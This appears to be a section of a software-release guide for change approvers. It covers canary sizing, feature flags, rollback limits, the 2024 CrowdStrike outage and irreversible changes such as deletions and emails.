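Some teams send each live request to both the live system and the new version, compare the answers, and discard the new version's. This tests the new version on realistic traffic, but if the two versions share a cache, each can make the other look faster than it is.

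Test systems can also differ from live ones in ways that hide faults. AWS's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments* describes a change that passed every test and then caused errors in production. Each service in the test environment had only one server, so the old and new versions never ran side by side there as they do during a gradual release. An approver who is told that a change worked "on a copy" should ask how the copy differs from the live system.

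### How large a canary has to be

During a canary release, the team compares the new version with the old one. In Google's example, the new version fails 20% of requests but receives only 5% of the traffic, so it raises the overall failure rate to just 1%. That may look like ordinary errors on a chart of the whole service, so the team has to count errors separately for each version.

If a fault strikes a share *f* of requests, the chance that *n* requests show it at least once is

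1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

The reasoning is the same as for a random sample of web pages. For a fault that strikes 1 request in 10,000:

| Requests to the new version | Chance that the fault appears at least once |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 95% |
| 46,000 | 99% |

As a rule of thumb, a limited release needs about 3/*f* requests to have a 95% chance of triggering a fault that affects a fraction *f* of requests. For a fault that affects one request in 10,000, that is 30,000 requests. If a shop gets 200,000 requests a day and sends 1% to the new version, it needs 15 days to reach that number. According to Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?*, a limited release is usually much shorter.

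Even then, somebody has to notice the fault among ordinary errors. If 1 request in 1,000 normally fails, 30,000 requests produce about 30 ordinary failures and 3 from the new fault, a difference that could easily be chance. The shop's canary would take 200 days to receive 400,000 requests, and by then the new fault would have added 40 failures to about 400 ordinary ones, which is twice the usual random variation of about 20.

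Large effects are much easier to detect. Spotify gives the example of using a canary to detect a fivefold rise in crashes. If 1 request in 1,000 normally causes a crash, that rise would give the shop's canary about 10 crashes in a day instead of 2.

An approver can ask how many requests the canary will handle, at what hours, and which results will stop the release. The hours matter because a canary run on a quiet night is weak evidence that the checkout can handle the traffic of a sale.

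Companies that use canaries report good results, but with few details. Davidovich and Chamley report in *Canary analysis* that the navigation company Waze estimates canaries can prevent a quarter of all its incidents, including most of those that affect users. Dauginis and Chen say in *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding* that more than 80% of service releases at their company, CloudKitchens, go through a canary, and they expect companies to need such safeguards as AI writes more code. The 80% figure doesn't measure how many faults the canaries catch.

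### Faults that escape a canary

The formula treats each request as a separate chance to see the fault. If the fault instead affects one customer in 10,000, and 3,000 customers make the 30,000 requests, the chance of seeing it falls from 95% to 26%. If it affects only German customers and the canary serves only British ones, the chance is zero, however long the team waits. A fault that takes ten days to fill a server's memory won't appear in a one-day canary. Microsoft's faulty gateway fix ran worldwide for more than three months before the outage.

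Damaged data can go unnoticed in a canary release because the requests that cause it still succeed. If the new version of an online shop records a £2 refund as £200, the customer gets a confirmation and the error rate stays the same. To catch this, the shop has to compare results, such as the average refund under each version. Keeping the canary release small may not limit the damage either, since both versions often write to the same database. If the new version runs on only 1% of the servers but writes wrong prices to the shared price list, every customer gets those prices.

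*Escaping Version Skew* (Ostrow, 2026) presents a scenario in which a new version saves data to a shared cache in a format that the old version can't read, so all the errors come from the old version. Google's automated canary service, described in *Canary analysis* (2018), checks whether the canary, or new version, is "meaningfully worse." In this scenario, the new version looks better, so a comparison alone would let the release continue. Google therefore advises teams to also set limits for the service as a whole.

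A canary release can itself cause a fault. GitLab's *Multi version compatibility* describes a browser that gets a page from the new version and sends its next request to a server running the old one, which returns an error because it doesn't recognise a new field. The code may work once every server has it, so the approver should ask whether the two versions can serve the same customer during the release.

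### Feature switches and automatic rollback

A feature switch, or feature flag, is a setting that turns part of a program on or off. AWS's *Implement change* explains that a team can deploy a feature with its switch off, turn it on gradually, and turn it off again without restoring an older version of the program. The shop could try a new refund rule on staff orders first. If problems start when the rule is turned on and stop when it is turned off, the rule is probably the cause, even if the same release contained fifty other changes.

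A feature switch controls only the code that checks it. If an agent adds a refund rule behind a switch but also changes a shared price function, turning off the rule leaves the price function changed. Switches can also interact, and ten on/off switches have 1,024 possible combinations. Before approving, it makes sense to ask for a test in which somebody turns the feature on, uses it, turns it off and confirms that the old behaviour has returned.

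Automatic rollback restores the previous version when a measurement crosses a limit. AWS's *OPS06-BP04 Automate testing and rollback* recommends setting these conditions in advance. Rollback can work within minutes at any hour, but it can't respond to a fault that the measurements miss.

Like a revert, a rollback restores only the code. *Production and deployment*, a programming tutorial, points out that it does not undo changes to stored data or calls to outside services. In Ostrow's scenario, rolling back increases the errors because it returns more servers to the old version, which cannot read the data still in the cache.

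According to AWS, the most common obstacle to rollback is a change in how programs exchange data or signals. In one of its examples, servers signal each other every 5 seconds and close the connection if a signal is late. A developer changes the interval to 10 seconds by editing a single number. During the release, servers running the old version disconnect from those running the new one. AWS considers such changes hard to analyse by reading.

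AWS avoids this problem by making the change in two releases. The first lets every server accept a 10-second gap, and the second makes them send signals 10 seconds apart. The same method works for a new data format if every server can read the format before any server writes it. AWS usually waits a few days between the two releases because a team can undo either one alone but can't safely undo both at once.

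For changes like these, the approver should ask for a rollback test. AWS tests rollbacks by putting the new version on about half of its test servers, then on all of them, and then reverting in stages while simulated traffic continues.

### CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs on other companies' computers and reads frequent content files describing new kinds of attack. According to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), CrowdStrike released a faulty file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the file affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total.

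CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch that had existed since February. A definitions file listed 21 fields for one type of attack description, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. In tests and earlier content files, the 21st field held a wildcard, which matches anything, so the sensor never looked up the missing value. The July file was the first to require a specific match in that field, which made the sensor read past the end of its list and crash Windows.

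Before release, CrowdStrike's validator compared the file with the definitions, which listed 21 fields, and the file passed. A person who made the same comparison would have approved it too. To find the fault by reading, they would have had to count the values in the sensor's code. Loading the file on an ordinary Windows computer with the sensor installed would very likely have exposed the fault quickly.

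CrowdStrike released new versions of its sensor first to its own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. None of these limits applied to content files. Adam Meyers, a senior vice-president, told a hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives (2024) that the company had not treated these files as code because they were only configuration information. The company released 10 to 12 content updates a day to keep up with attackers, and each was "distributed to all customers in one session".

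CrowdStrike also relied on the validator, a stress test in March, and four earlier releases of the same type that had caused no trouble. None of those releases had used the 21st field, so their success was no evidence that the field worked.

A canary would have worked well for this fault. The fault could crash any computer that ran a recent Windows sensor and loaded the file, so *f* was probably close to 1, and a first group of 1,000 computers would have been more than enough to reveal it. The team would have had to count computers that stopped reporting as failures, since a crashed computer can't report an error.

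CrowdStrike published its analysis on 6 August, with some of the fixes still to come:

| Weakness | Change | Date |
|---|---|---|
| The build process did not compare the number of fields with the number of values | The build tools now check that they match | 27 July |
| The sensor could read past the end of its list | The sensor checks the list's length first | Written 25 July, general release due by 9 August |
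| Tests used a wildcard in the 21st field | Tests put a specific value in every field | By 6 August |
| The validator relied on the definitions file | The validator rejects content that uses more fields than the sensor supplies | Due by 19 August |
| Content went to all customers at once | A canary comes first, then larger groups, with a wait between them | By 6 August |

Customers can now also delay content updates, though Meyers warned that those who wait go without the latest information about threats. CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) says that customers can lock their computers to a particular content version and that the sensor can detect repeated crashes and switch to a safe mode. It doesn't say how many bad updates these measures have stopped.

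Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it but did not repair those that had crashed. At first, technicians had to fix them by hand. CrowdStrike introduced automated methods on 22 July, and about 99% of the sensors were back online by 29 July.

Cloudflare's outage in November 2025 also involved a faulty data file that went to the whole network, so settings and content files need the same limits as code. For the online shop, these files include tax rates, redirect lists and shared page blocks. Before approving a change to one, a reviewer should ask whether anyone has loaded the new file into the program that uses it, which group will get it first, and where the last working copy is.

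### Changes that nobody can undo

AWS avoids "one-way doors", its term for choices that are hard to reverse. A canary release can limit how many people such a change affects, but it can't restore what they have lost. AWS's *Redeploy and roll back a deployment with CodeDeploy* gives the example of a release that deletes files and then fails for an unrelated reason. CodeDeploy automatically restores the previous version of the program but can't recover the deleted files.

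Emails can't be reliably recalled once sent, even in a limited release. Suppose an agent writes "50% off" instead of "5% off" in a voucher email, and the shop sends it to 1% of its 200,000 customers as a trial. The shop then has 2,000 vouchers to honour or withdraw. A trial of a web page has a similar problem, because the first visitors may include a search engine's crawler or a partner site that copies the text.

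A person should therefore review these changes before a release of any size. In a reach assessment, they are the ones for which the answer to "Can the shop undo it?" is no. The evidence to ask for depends on the change:

- For a deletion, the approver needs the number of records, a sample of them, and proof that somebody has successfully restored the latest backup.
- For an email, they need the finished message in a test inbox and the number of recipients.
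- For a public page, they need the facts on it compared with the shop's own records.

A team can often postpone an irreversible step. It could hide old records for 30 days before deleting them, hold outgoing emails for an hour, or keep a new page behind a login until an editor approves it. The delay helps only if somebody uses it to check the result.

As with Microsoft's gateway fix, a long wait can also make it harder to go back. If the shop hides its old price table for a month, it may end the month with thousands of orders that exist only in the new format. It would then have to convert those orders before restoring the old table.
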